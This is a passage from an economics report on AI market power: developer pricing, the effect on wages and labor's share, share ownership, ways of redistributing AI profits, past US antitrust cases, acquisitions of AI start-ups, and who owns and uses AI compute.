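A profit-seeking developer raises the price of its AI over time because workers leave the affected occupation and stop competing with the AI. Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a developer with a social mandate should mostly avoid using its market power, except perhaps for a few years if its AI replaces low-paid workers. Protecting low-paid jobs is a limited way to help the poor. Cashiers, for example, live in households that are on average at the 42nd percentile of income, and many of the poorest households have no earnings to protect.

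By the same formula, a monopolist whose AI cost 20 to run would charge only about 30 in the task example. This assumes an elasticity of 3, and with an elasticity of 1.5 the long-run price would be 60. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, households spend a fixed share of their income on the sector that uses AI, so lower prices bring that sector no extra revenue. The AI supplier therefore usually charges as much as firms will accept.

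Lehr and Restrepo leave out the cost of training. Developers have to recover that cost too, so one with a social mandate could still charge somewhat more than running cost. They also leave out catastrophic risks, which might justify slower deployment. Restrepo is a member of Anthropic's economic advisory council.

### When wages fall as well as labor's share

Average pay equals output per worker multiplied by labor's share of output, so pay can rise while the share falls. If output per worker doubled, pay would fall only if labor's share dropped by more than half, for example from 53% to less than 26.5%.

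How far labor's share of income falls depends on what AI still cannot do. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect labor to keep a substantial share as long as people must do some essential tasks. If AI can draft a thousand bridge designs a day but an engineer has to check each one, the engineer's time limits output and becomes more valuable. Once AI can do every essential task, human work no longer limits output, and labor's share falls toward zero.

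Wages can then fall while output grows. If AI can do a clerk's work for $5,000 a year, no employer will pay a clerk much more than that, and the limit drops as AI gets cheaper. A shortage of compute could hold wages up for a while by keeping AI expensive. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* finds that AI raises wages unless it can replace labor far more readily than estimates from older technology suggest.

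Before AI can do everything, some workers' wages may fall while others' rise. In Jackson and Kanik's model, replaceable workers' pay falls as AI improves, while the pay of people such as nurses, who are neither replaced by AI nor needed to produce it, grows in line with the economy. The pay of people who build AI grows faster still. In the simplest version of the model, where only they produce AI, the ratio of their pay to that of replaceable workers doubles each time AI's productivity doubles.

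### Returns to capital under perfect competition

Perfect competition would remove monopoly rent but not the ordinary return that investors need to keep their money in data centers and other capital. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 55 goes to workers, 35 to the owners of capital as an ordinary return and 10 to monopolists. More competition could move at most 10 to workers and customers. If AI and robots later did all the work, the owners of capital could receive nearly all of the 100 without any market power. AI would sell at cost, but almost all of that cost would be payments for machines, buildings, land and energy.

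Growiec and colleagues expect most of this income to go to the owners of physical capital, such as compute and robots. They expect AI software's share to shrink because software is easy to copy onto more machines, while the machines remain scarce. That share might not shrink if one developer keeps the best software to itself, and their framework does not settle the question of market power.

*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* includes ownership in a model of household saving. Automation lowers household consumption in a scenario with concentrated ownership and raises it in one with broader ownership and larger productivity gains. A rough comparison with US data places the US near the boundary between these scenarios. The scenarios also differ in other ways, such as how quickly old equipment becomes obsolete, so comparing them does not isolate the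 effect of ownership.

### Who owns the shares

The poorer half of US households by wealth held 1.1% of company shares and mutual funds in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*. If companies paid out an extra $100 billion in proportion to these holdings, the poorer half would receive $1.1 billion, or about $16 per household.

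The richest 1% held $28.3 trillion of shares and mutual funds in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%*. The next 9% held $20.9 trillion, according to its *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the 90th to 99th*. Federal Reserve data show that the richest 0.1% alone held $13.3 trillion in early 2026.

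The Federal Reserve separately counts pension rights, which are spread more widely. In early 2026 the richest 1% held 11.8% of the wealth in defined-contribution pensions, where each saver has an individual account. This figure is the sum of two Federal Reserve series, *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the 99th to 99.9th* percentiles and *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%*.

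Savers with such accounts gain directly when the shares in them rise. In a defined-benefit pension, the employer promises a set income, so a rise in share prices mainly reduces what the employer or taxpayers must contribute. The richest 1% held 6.6% of defined-benefit pension wealth, according to the Federal Reserve.

Employees of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic receive part of their pay in shares. This has made some of them very rich, but these companies employ few people compared with the number whose work AI could replace.

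When foreigners own shares in an AI supplier, some of its profit goes to their countries. Norway has no leading AI developer, but its state fund owns small stakes in most of the world's large listed companies. In the task example, a country that paid a fee of 99 would roughly break even if its residents owned half the supplier, because half of the supplier's profit of 79 would offset the country's loss of 39. Poor countries have little money to buy such stakes. Even for countries that can afford them, share prices already reflect the profits investors expect, so buyers earn unusually high returns only if AI suppliers do better than expected.

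### Five ways to spread the gains

| Measure | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Price cap | The fees firms pay for AI | The supplier can raise any fee the cap leaves out |
| Tax on rents | Who keeps the supplier's profit | Profits may be small at first, or abroad |
| Public stake | Who owns the capital | Existing owners must sell or give up shares |
| Windfall pledge | Who receives exceptionally large profits | Developers can revise it |
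| Retraining | What displaced workers can earn | It needs jobs that AI cannot do more cheaply |

In Jackson and Kanik's model, capping the price of AI at the competitive level removes all the damage from monopoly. A real regulator would have to work out that level from costs that developers seldom publish. A cap set too low would discourage investment in better models and might lead a supplier to leave a small country.

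A tax on profits redistributes money without changing prices. Jackson and Kanik find that such a tax cannot fully compensate displaced workers at first, because their wages start falling before the monopolist's profit becomes large. In one simulation, the tax raises enough only once AI is about six times as productive as when firms first adopted it. Until then, the government also has to tax people whose pay AI has raised. In the third quarter of 2026, a tax on developers' profits would have collected nothing from OpenAI or Anthropic. Nvidia made large profits, but the US government would have collected most of the tax on them.

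An importing country could instead tax the use of AI. In the task example, a tax of 40 would force a supplier that charges 99 to cut its fee to about 59, because firms won't pay more than 100 in total. The government would collect 40 at the supplier's expense. But if competition had already brought the fee down to 21, the supplier could not absorb the tax and customers would pay it. Lehr and Restrepo oppose taxes on AI because they expect that a monopolist would already have restricted AI use too much.

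Growiec and colleagues expect a tax on AI software, such as a charge per token, to lose its effect as software's share of income shrinks. They prefer taxes on capital, including compute and robots, with the proceeds paid equally to everyone. Owners could move their capital abroad to avoid these taxes, so the taxes would work better if countries acted together.

Growiec and colleagues also favor universal basic capital, in which everyone receives an equal claim on companies' income. People could not sell their claims, because ownership would otherwise soon become concentrated again. A 25% public stake brings in the same money as a 25% tax on profits, but the stake may be harder for owners to avoid. If the shares carry votes, the stake also gives the public some influence over how a company uses its AI. If the government bought the stake at the market price, it would transfer little wealth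 to the public. Requiring companies to issue it new shares for free would transfer more, at the expense of existing shareholders, including pension savers.

A windfall pledge is a developer's promise to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors proposed a "windfall clause" in 2020. In their illustrative schedule, a company gives away 1% of any profit between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and a larger percentage above that. World output is about $120 trillion a year. If Nvidia's profit stayed at its latest rate of about $260 billion a year, it would owe about $1.4 billion a year under this schedule, around half a percent of its profit. The clause would redistribute little money unless profits became several times larger than any company's today.

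Such promises are also hard to enforce. OpenAI used to cap its investors' returns at a fixed multiple of their investment, with any excess going to its mission of benefiting humanity. When it restructured in October 2025, it replaced the cap with ordinary shares, and its nonprofit foundation received about 26% of the company. The foundation now benefits from any rise in OpenAI's value, but investors' returns are no longer limited.

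Retraining helps displaced workers produce more in other jobs, so an importing country can gain even when the AI fee is higher. If retraining let the worker in the task example produce 90 instead of 60, the country would gain at any fee below 90, before the cost of the training. Jackson and Kanik find that when people move from replaceable work into building AI, more of them earn the higher wage, but the gap between the two wages stays the same. The new builders make AI cheaper, which lowers replaceable workers' wages as builders' wages fall. If AI could eventually do every job more cheaply than a person, retraining would no longer raise anyone's pay, and people without capital would have to rely on transfers or a public stake.

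## What antitrust cases did to earlier dominant technology firms

Taxes and public stakes redistribute a dominant firm's profits after it has earned them. Antitrust law can act earlier by stopping the firm from excluding competitors that might have won some of those profits. The US government has sued several companies that dominated one technology and had a chance to dominate the next.

| Company | Lawsuit filed | Result | Next technology | Who led it |
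|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | 1906 | Broken up, 1911 | Gasoline for cars | Its successors, with rivals such as Texaco |
| AT&T | 1949 | Patents opened, 1956 | Transistors and computers | Texas Instruments, Intel, IBM |
| IBM | 1969 | Case dropped, 1982 | Personal computers | Microsoft and Intel |
| AT&T | 1974 | Broken up, 1984 | Mobile phones and the internet | Many firms, including its successors |
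| Microsoft | 1998 | Rules on conduct, 2002 | Web search and smartphones | Google and Apple |

### Standard Oil and gasoline

In the late 19th century, Standard Oil had up to 90% of America's capacity to refine crude oil into kerosene for lamps. *The Problem of Bigness* (Lamoreaux, 2019) attributes its rise more to secret railroad discounts than to any early advantage in efficiency. The Justice Department filed charges in 1906, according to ABA Journal's *May 15, 1911, Supreme Court Orders Standard Oil Breakup*, and five years later the Supreme Court ordered the company split into 34 companies.

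By the time Standard Oil was broken up in 1911, its share of refining had fallen below 70%. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil*, a critique of the case, attributes the decline to new oil fields in Texas and the arrival of Texaco, Gulf and Shell. Gasoline had also begun to outsell kerosene in 1910.

The breakup did not make Standard Oil's owners poorer. They received shares in the successor companies, and the fortune of its founder, John D. Rockefeller, grew from about $300 million in 1911 to more than $900 million by the end of 1913. *Titan Agonistes* (Reksulak, Shughart and colleagues, 2004) found that the main events in the case had no statistically significant effect on shareholders' returns, and concluded that investors expected the breakup to fail. This is plausible, because the same people at first owned all 34 companies and had little reason to want them to compete. But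 it does not explain why Rockefeller's wealth then tripled, and the paper found the usual explanations inadequate.

The breakup of Standard Oil may still have sped up the next advance in refining. William Burton, a chemist at Standard's Indiana subsidiary, was developing thermal cracking, which more than doubled the gasoline obtained from a barrel of crude. Standard's head office thought it foolhardy to build the process at full scale, and Burton got permission only after the subsidiary became independent.

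Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, estimate that patenting in oil-related fields rose 14.9% relative to similar fields after the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911. They counted a field as oil-related if a patent in it from the 1930s had "oil" in its title or its owner's name, because earlier patent records are poor. Fields that grew quickly for other reasons, such as the spread of cars, were more likely to contain such a patent, so the method may overstate the effect of the breakup.

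### The 1956 decree and Bell's patents

The evidence on AT&T is better. Its local telephone companies bought equipment from its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, which used inventions from its research arm, Bell Labs. In 1949 the government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against this, and AT&T kept Western Electric when it settled in January 1956. In return, it agreed to license all its existing patents free of charge and to stay out of every business except telecommunications.

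*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) studied how other inventors used Bell's patents. The decree opened 7,820 of them, or 1.3% of all US patents in force, and 58% had their main use outside telecommunications. A new patent must cite the earlier inventions it builds on, so Watzinger and colleagues counted how often other companies' patents cited each Bell patent.

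To estimate how many citations the Bell patents would have received without the decree, the study matched 4,533 Bell patents published before the lawsuit with 70,180 patents owned by others. Matched patents had the same publication year, technology class and number of citations before 1949. Citations to the two groups moved together until 1954. Citations to the Bell patents then pulled ahead in 1955, when people in the industry could already expect a settlement, and the gap closed in 1960, about when the average Bell patent in the sample expired.

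Between 1955 and 1960, other companies cited each Bell patent an average of 0.135 times a year. Without the 1956 consent decree, the figure would have been about 0.115, so the decree raised follow-on invention by 17%. Across all 7,820 patents, that is roughly 1,000 extra citations. Watzinger and colleagues value the resulting inventions at up to $5.7 billion in recent dollars, an upper limit that assumes none of them would have existed without the decree.

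After the decree, individual inventors and young, small companies increased their citations of Bell's patents by 32%, and everyone else by about 6%. Before the decree, Bell charged royalties of 1% to 6% of a product's price and offered lower rates to companies that licensed their own patents in return, but start-ups had few patents to trade.

Other companies cited Bell's patents more often after 1955, and the evidence suggests that free access caused the increase. General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT already had agreements to use the patents, so they gained nothing from the decree, and they did not cite the patents more often after 1955. If Bell's fields had simply become more popular in the mid-1950s, these four companies would probably have cited the patents more often too.

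Almost none of the increase came from telephone equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. Anyone could now copy a Bell telephone without paying, but there was hardly anyone to sell it to, because Bell's local companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by others. A witness told Congress that a free patent was "rather a useless thing" to a manufacturer with no market.

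In other industries, inventors could reach customers without going through Bell. The decree also assured them that AT&T would never enter those industries as a competitor, so part of the 17% may come from that ban rather than the free patents. Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947, but other companies built the semiconductor industry. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore credited the lawsuit with helping that industry get started.

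The court order in the Google search case resembles the 1956 decree because it gives competitors some of Google's data but lets Google keep paying to be the default search engine. If the Bell result carries over, the data will help most in products that can reach users without being the default, such as a chatbot that people seek out. Open-weight AI models are like Bell's free patents because a small company can build on them but still has to find customers.

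### IBM and the price of software

In the 1960s IBM made roughly 70% of America's large computers. It supplied programs and engineers' help at no extra charge to customers who leased its machines, so independent software companies had to compete with free products. The government sued IBM in January 1969. That June, IBM announced that it would charge separately for much of its software and services, and it cut hardware prices by 3%.

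The earlier example of a bundled AI assistant shows why this mattered. The specialist could not cover its costs because the office-software supplier gave its own assistant away. If the supplier charged $10 for it, the specialist could charge up to $17 instead of $7 and make a profit.

IBM began pricing its software separately from its hardware without a court order. People who took part in the decision have described antitrust pressure as a major reason for it, but software was also becoming expensive to write, and IBM might eventually have charged for it anyway. Independent software companies grew quickly in the 1970s.

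IBM then helped create the technology that displaced it. Its personal computer, released in 1981, used an Intel processor and a Microsoft operating system, and IBM allowed Microsoft to sell the system to other manufacturers. Compaq and others soon made cheaper machines that ran the same programs. Customers who switched to these machines still needed Microsoft's operating system, so Microsoft took much of the profit. The government dropped its antitrust case against IBM in January 1982, after 13 years, saying it was without merit.

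### The 1984 breakup of AT&T

In 1982, AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies. The government had sued in 1974, complaining that AT&T would not connect competitors' equipment and long-distance services to its local networks. In January 1984, the local companies became seven independent firms, the "Baby Bells", which had to give all long-distance companies equal access. They could also buy equipment from anyone. The share of the local companies' equipment purchases that went to Western Electric, AT&T's equipment maker, fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986.

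Watzinger and Schnitzer compared technologies in which Bell had often patented before the lawsuit with closely related ones in which it had not. After the breakup was announced, patenting by American inventors rose 19% more in Bell's technologies than in the related ones, or by 1,065 patents a year. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 7% to 31%. Other telecommunications companies also raised their research spending from about 4% of sales to 6%, so the extra patents probably reflect more invention and not just more patent filing.

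Many people had feared that breaking up AT&T would harm Bell Labs, which the company could afford to run partly because it was a monopoly. Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated how many patents Bell would have filed without the breakup by combining the patent counts of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, which together had closely tracked Bell's before 1982. Bell and its successors filed 107 fewer patents a year than estimated, a fall of 24%, but about 16 more a year that ranked among the most cited in their field. IBM makes up almost half of the comparison group, and its own antitrust case ended on the day the breakup was announced. If that freed IBM to invent more, the comparison exaggerates Bell's decline.

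Bell had sometimes held back inventions that threatened its business. One of its engineers developed an answering machine in 1934, but managers kept it secret because they feared that people would make fewer calls if their calls could be recorded. After the breakup, a company that shelved such a product risked losing the sale to a competitor. Patents also came to cover a wider range of technical approaches.

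Companies that already held patents accounted for 63% of the increase in patenting. A breakup therefore seems to do the most good when capable competitors are ready to enter the market. There are many such competitors in AI models and some in accelerators, but none in the most advanced lithography machines.

Some of the gains from the breakup of AT&T went abroad. The United States had a trade surplus of $1.1 billion in telecommunications equipment in 1978 and a deficit of $2.6 billion in 1988, as the Baby Bells and their customers bought from foreign manufacturers. More competition can benefit customers and inventors while moving profit out of the country.

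The settlement freed AT&T to sell computers, but the company did badly in that business. It bought the computer maker NCR in 1991 and spun it off five years later. The Baby Bells became important mobile phone companies and merged with one another. One of them bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name.

### Microsoft and the web browser

Microsoft's Windows ran on more than 90% of personal computers in the late 1990s. Netscape's web browser threatened that position because programmers could write applications for the browser instead of Windows, and those applications would run on any computer. Microsoft gave away its own browser with Windows and used contracts to discourage computer makers and internet providers from promoting Netscape's.

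The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in May 1998, and two years later a judge ordered the company split in two. In 2001 an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly but overturned the breakup. A new judge approved a settlement in 2002 that barred Microsoft from punishing computer makers for promoting rival software and required it to publish technical details that other programs needed to work well with Windows.

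This came too late for Netscape, because Microsoft's browser already had more than 90% of users. Microsoft paid Netscape's owner, AOL, $750 million in a private settlement in 2003, and AOL disbanded what was left of Netscape that year.

Google and Apple won the next markets, search and phones. Microsoft spent heavily on its Bing search engine and on phone software but remained far behind in both. It did better in AI, where it invested early in OpenAI and rented computing power to the company.

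### Whether the law or technology displaced IBM and Microsoft

Skeptics conclude that new technology would have displaced IBM and Microsoft without any lawsuits. The government won no judgment in the IBM case, and the settlement with Microsoft did not revive the browser market. Small computers and web search succeeded because they did not depend on the older products. Both companies also had reason to move slowly on the new technology, since cheap computers could take sales from IBM's large ones and programs that ran on the web made Windows less necessary.

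The argument that antitrust enforcement mattered depends on what the companies might have done without it. IBM could have written its own operating system for the personal computer, or insisted on owning Microsoft's. In the early 2000s Microsoft controlled the browser through which most people reached Google, and it could have made Google harder to use. Bill Gates said in 2019 that the antitrust case had distracted Microsoft, and that without it most people would be using a Microsoft phone system instead of Google's Android. His claim supports this argument, though it also gives him a convenient excuse for the failure of Microsoft's phone system.

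The IBM and Microsoft cases have no equivalent of the 70,180 comparison patents, so nobody can measure how much the law contributed. Most likely, new technology gave challengers their opportunity, and the threat of legal action made it riskier for the incumbents to block them. The 1956 decree is the only one of the five cases with good evidence that a legal remedy helped outsiders build a new industry.

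New technology may do less to weaken dominant firms this time. A personal computer did not need a mainframe, and a search engine worked on any computer with a browser. AI models need accelerators and data centers, and an assistant that acts for its user on a phone needs permission from the operating system. The companies that control these have more ways to hold back an AI developer than IBM had to hold back Compaq. ChatGPT still reached a very large audience while relying on Microsoft as a supplier and investor.

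### Buying a challenger

A dominant firm can also buy the company that threatens it. Suppose a drug company makes a profit of $100 million a year from a medicine, and a start-up is developing a similar one. Finishing the new medicine would cost the equivalent of $20 million a year. If the start-up competed, it would earn $40 million a year before that cost, and the drug company's profit would fall to $55 million.

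| What the drug company does | Its yearly profit, before the purchase price |
|---|---|
| Lets the start-up compete | $55 million |
| Buys the start-up and finishes the new drug | $95 million |
| Buys the start-up and abandons the new drug | $100 million |

If one company owned both drugs, they would bring in $115 million, only $15 million more than the old drug alone, because the new one would mostly take sales from the old. The extra revenue does not cover the $20 million cost, so the owner abandons the project. The start-up would have gone ahead on its own and made $20 million a year. The drug company gains $45 million a year from the purchase, so it can offer the start-up's owners more than twice what they would earn by competing. Patients lose a second treatment and a lower price.

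Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma looked for this behavior in *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), using the histories of more than 16,000 drug projects. Acquired projects that treated the same condition in the same way as one of the buyer's own drugs were about 23% less likely to continue than other acquired projects. The difference was greatest when the buyer faced little competition or had many years left on its patent, and so had more profit to protect.

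"Killer Acquisitions", a study of deals in the drug industry, estimates that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in its sample were made to end a competing project. These deals clustered just below the value at which companies must notify US authorities of a merger. That suggests some buyers arranged them to avoid scrutiny, since a deal's size has no obvious connection with whether the two companies' drugs overlap.

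The share for AI start-ups could be higher or lower. Records show when a drug company stops a clinical trial, but a software company can abandon a product and use its code and engineers elsewhere. Technology companies often keep what they buy. Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 and made it far larger. Korinek and Vipra recount that Google bought the British AI developer DeepMind in 2014 and later merged it with its own AI team. The combined group makes Gemini. The public still got the technology, but one fewer independent company could compete with Google.

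A ban on such purchases would also reduce funding for start-ups. Many investors fund them because they hope to sell them to a large company, and some would stop if they could only get their money back from start-ups that competed with Google or Nvidia.

### Licensing the technology and hiring the staff

Since 2024 large companies have often obtained a start-up's technology and staff without buying the company. Microsoft's $650 million deal with Inflection AI was an early example. In August 2024 Google made a similar deal with the chatbot developer Character.AI, for a reported $2.7 billion, and rehired its two founders. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed the designs of Groq, a start-up that made chips for running AI models, and hired its founder and other senior staff. The reported price was about $20 billion, nearly three times Groq's valuation three months earlier.

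Nvidia may have paid that much because Groq's technology is worth more when Nvidia can sell it to every large data center. Nvidia said it would build the technology into its own systems, so this is not a case of buying a product to abandon it. But as in the drug example, the high price may also reflect a wish to protect its position, since a company that earns tens of billions of dollars a quarter would pay a lot to avoid even a small chance of losing its lead.

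These deals have the main effects of a merger. The start-up still exists legally and its investors get paid, but the people who could have made it a serious competitor now work for the dominant firm. US law generally requires companies to report large purchases of shares or assets in advance. A non-exclusive license usually does not count as a purchase of assets, and hiring people does not count either.

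Authorities can still investigate a deal that nobody had to report. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team and licensing of its technology together amounted to a merger. It approved the merger because Inflection had too few users to be an important competitor. Germany's authority also considered the deal a merger but had no power to review it because Inflection did little business in Germany.

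The European Commission took the same view of the deal, and seven EU countries had asked it to investigate. It had to stop when the EU's highest court ruled, in an unrelated case, that countries could not refer mergers they had no power to review themselves. In the United States, according to press reports, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined the Inflection deal and the Justice Department examined Google's deal with Character.AI. The FTC's chairman said in January 2026 that the agency would look at whether companies were using such deals to avoid merger review.

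The British decision shows that authorities can treat a license and a group of hires as a merger. They may still approve it, because a start-up with a strong team but few customers has little market share. To object, an authority would have to predict what the team might have built.

### Slow cases and the ruling for Meta

The cases in the table took four to 13 years from first filing to final result. But in AI markets, newer models can replace all the most popular ones within a year, so a court may have to rule on a market that no longer exists.

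The FTC and 46 states sued Meta, then called Facebook, in December 2020 over what the FTC called a "years-long course of anticompetitive conduct", according to the American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021). The FTC wanted Meta to sell Instagram, which it bought in 2012, and WhatsApp, which it bought in 2014. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025.

The FTC had to prove that Meta still had a monopoly when the case was decided. The agency defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, which left out TikTok and YouTube. Judge Boasberg found that Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at posts from friends. Most of the rest went to videos from strangers, for which TikTok and YouTube were close substitutes. Once he included them in the market, Meta's share was too small to show a monopoly.

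The ruling in Meta's favor does not establish that its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 were harmless at the time. Challenging the Instagram purchase in 2012 would have been difficult too, because the company had 13 employees and no revenue, which would have made it hard to prove that it would become a major competitor. The FTC appealed the ruling in January 2026.

Delay also favors a company that is breaking the law. Suppose an illegal contract earns a firm $3 billion a year, and a court orders it to stop after six years. The firm has made $18 billion by then. A US government antitrust suit normally ends with an order about future conduct, not a fine. Competitors can sue separately for three times their losses, but a company that never got started has trouble proving what it lost. This weakens the case for delaying government help to small AI developers, since waiting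 is safe only if the law can stop exclusion in time.

### Action on AI in late 2026

Merger review is faster because the authority acts before the companies combine. The main test in late 2026 is Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that the Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia could use Hugging Face to steer developers toward its own chips and software. European regulators are examining Nvidia's promise to keep the site open to all chipmakers, and ten civil society groups have asked them for a formal investigation.

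The European Commission may have trouble claiming jurisdiction over the case. It normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in EU sales, and Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is about $150 million. A site that many developers use for free can matter a great deal to competition and still fall below a sales threshold.

In 2024 the European Commission reviewed Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a small Israeli company whose software divides work among accelerators. The deal fell below the revenue thresholds for EU review, but Italy used a national power to examine small mergers and referred the case to the Commission. Although the Commission approved the deal, Nvidia asked an EU court to rule that the Commission should never have reviewed it. A judgment is due on December 16, 2026. If Nvidia wins, the Commission will find it harder to examine purchases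 of AI start-ups with little revenue.

The FTC is also reportedly investigating Arm, which licenses processor designs to other chipmakers. Arm has begun to compete with some of those customers in data center chips, so it has a reason to give them worse terms or later access. This is closer to the complaint about Bell's local networks than the Hugging Face deal is, because Arm's customers already depend on its designs.

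Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, argues that authorities should act while the AI market is still taking shape, because early leaders may become hard to displace. Corrigan also cites research suggesting that innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls, since firms with thin profits can't pay for research and rivals copy what they invent. AI developers are losing money, so they may already be near that point, but their suppliers are a long way from it.

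### What antitrust law leaves alone

When the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil, it also held that a company's size is not illegal in itself. Lamoreaux explains that the government had to prove Standard had grown by shutting out competitors rather than by normal development. Companies that grew by inventing something were a harder problem, because a rule strict enough to stop their growth might also stop the inventing. If an AI developer took 90% of the market because its model was much better than any other, it would not break antitrust law.

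In a 2004 case, the US Supreme Court said that charging a monopoly price is lawful, because the hope of doing so encourages companies to take risks. The complaint was that Verizon, a successor to two of the Baby Bells, gave competitors poor access to its local network. The court refused to treat this as an antitrust violation, partly because regulators already supervised that access. An AI developer that a cloud company turned away would probably also have difficulty winning an antitrust case in an American court. European law makes it somewhat easier to require access. It also lets authorities punish excessive prices, though they rarely do.

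Antitrust law also can't prevent scarcity rent. SK Hynix can earn its very high margins without doing anything wrong, as long as customers want more memory than it can make. A court could stop memory makers from agreeing to limit production, but only new factories would end a shortage that isn't caused by collusion.

Even where a company has broken the law, a breakup works only if its parts can function separately. AT&T's local companies had their own networks and customers. American Tobacco, which the Supreme Court ordered dissolved in 1911, was harder to divide because, according to American Action Forum's *A History of Failure*, a single department had bought tobacco leaf for the whole group. A company whose cloud, models and applications share the same data centers would be hard to divide for the same reason. Splitting ASML would create a second supplier of advanced lithography machines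 only if each half could build a complete machine.

ASML is based in the Netherlands, TSMC in Taiwan and SK Hynix in South Korea. An American or European court can penalize foreign companies for conduct that harms its own market, but it would need the home government's cooperation to reorganize them. A small country that buys all its AI from abroad has even less influence, since a supplier could leave its market if the penalties cost more than the sales were worth. No competition authority can overrule a government that decides to stop exports. If China withholds gallium or the United States withholds accelerators, the countries that depend on them have to negotiate or find another source.

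## Whether incumbents' money turns into a lasting lead in AI capability

Antitrust law does not stop a dominant firm from spending lawful profits on AI. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are spending heavily on data centers. This spending will give them lasting control of the best AI only if it buys compute that others can't get, that compute produces better models, and rivals can't catch up.

### Who owns AI compute and who uses it

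Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It counts each chip by how many operations it can do per second compared with an H100, an Nvidia AI chip. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s.

The owners let others use much of their hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little, yet they are among the largest users. The table gives estimates of use for December 2025, covering research, training and serving customers, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column draws on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

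| Developer | Compute used, thousands of H100 equivalents | Likely range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta's AI lab | 996 | 606–1,638 | Meta |
| xAI | 615 | 551–700 | xAI |

New chips take months to install, so perhaps 16 million of the 20 million were running. If so, the five developers used 38% of the world's working compute. The rest went to smaller developers, cloud customers, and uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see on Instagram. The three independent developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, used 22% of working compute, or about 30% if only 12 million chips were running.

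Google owned about a quarter of all AI compute, roughly three times what its own AI lab used. It could have given the lab more, but about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). xAI went further in 2026, agreeing to rent Anthropic a whole data center, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of another, for up to $15 billion a year. A company with plenty of compute and too few customers can earn more by renting its servers to a competitor than by using them itself.

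Cloud companies keep some control over the servers they rent out. When a cloud company runs a developer's model on its own service, the developer may be unable to use those servers for research instead, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

The independents' share of compute is also growing. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, or fourfold a year, while the world's roughly tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled theirs every year while the total tripled, they would have about 36% after two years and 84% after five. After that, their compute could grow hardly any faster than chip production. Incumbents' profits therefore let them own most compute, but newcomers may be the companies that use the most of it for leading models.

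### How much capability compute buys

Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability score and, for some models, estimates how much computing the training took.

| Model | Released | Training compute, trillion trillion operations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, China) | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

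Grok 4 was trained with nearly eight times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored no higher. Kimi K2.5 used about a quarter as much as GPT-4 but scored 22 points higher, because methods had improved over the almost three years between them. The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and the three newer models' scores are too close to rank with confidence. Still, the errors would have to be enormous for scores to simply rise with training compute.

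Compute matters more for reaching a capability first than for catching up. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A developer with that much compute can run the experiments that its followers skip. A large budget therefore helps a developer get there first, but how much that is worth depends on how soon others catch up.

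### When a lead feeds itself

Early arrival would be worth a great deal if the best AI could find the next improvements faster than anyone else's. Let A be the amount of research a developer's AI can do in a year. A simple equation for its growth is

dA/dt = kA^n

Here k reflects compute and staff, and n is how strongly today's capability speeds up progress. Better AI raises n by doing research faster, but improvements become harder to find once the easy ones are gone, which lowers n.

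Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(n−1). If n is above 1, the more capable developer grows by a larger percentage and its proportional lead widens. If n is below 1, the follower grows by a larger percentage. At exactly 1, a developer that is twice as capable stays twice as capable.

The table follows a leader that starts at 2 and a follower that starts at 1, with k at 0.5 a year for both.

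| | Follower | Leader | Leader ÷ follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| n = 0.8, after 2 years | 2.5 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| n = 0.8, after 4 years | 5.4 | 8.9 | 1.7 |
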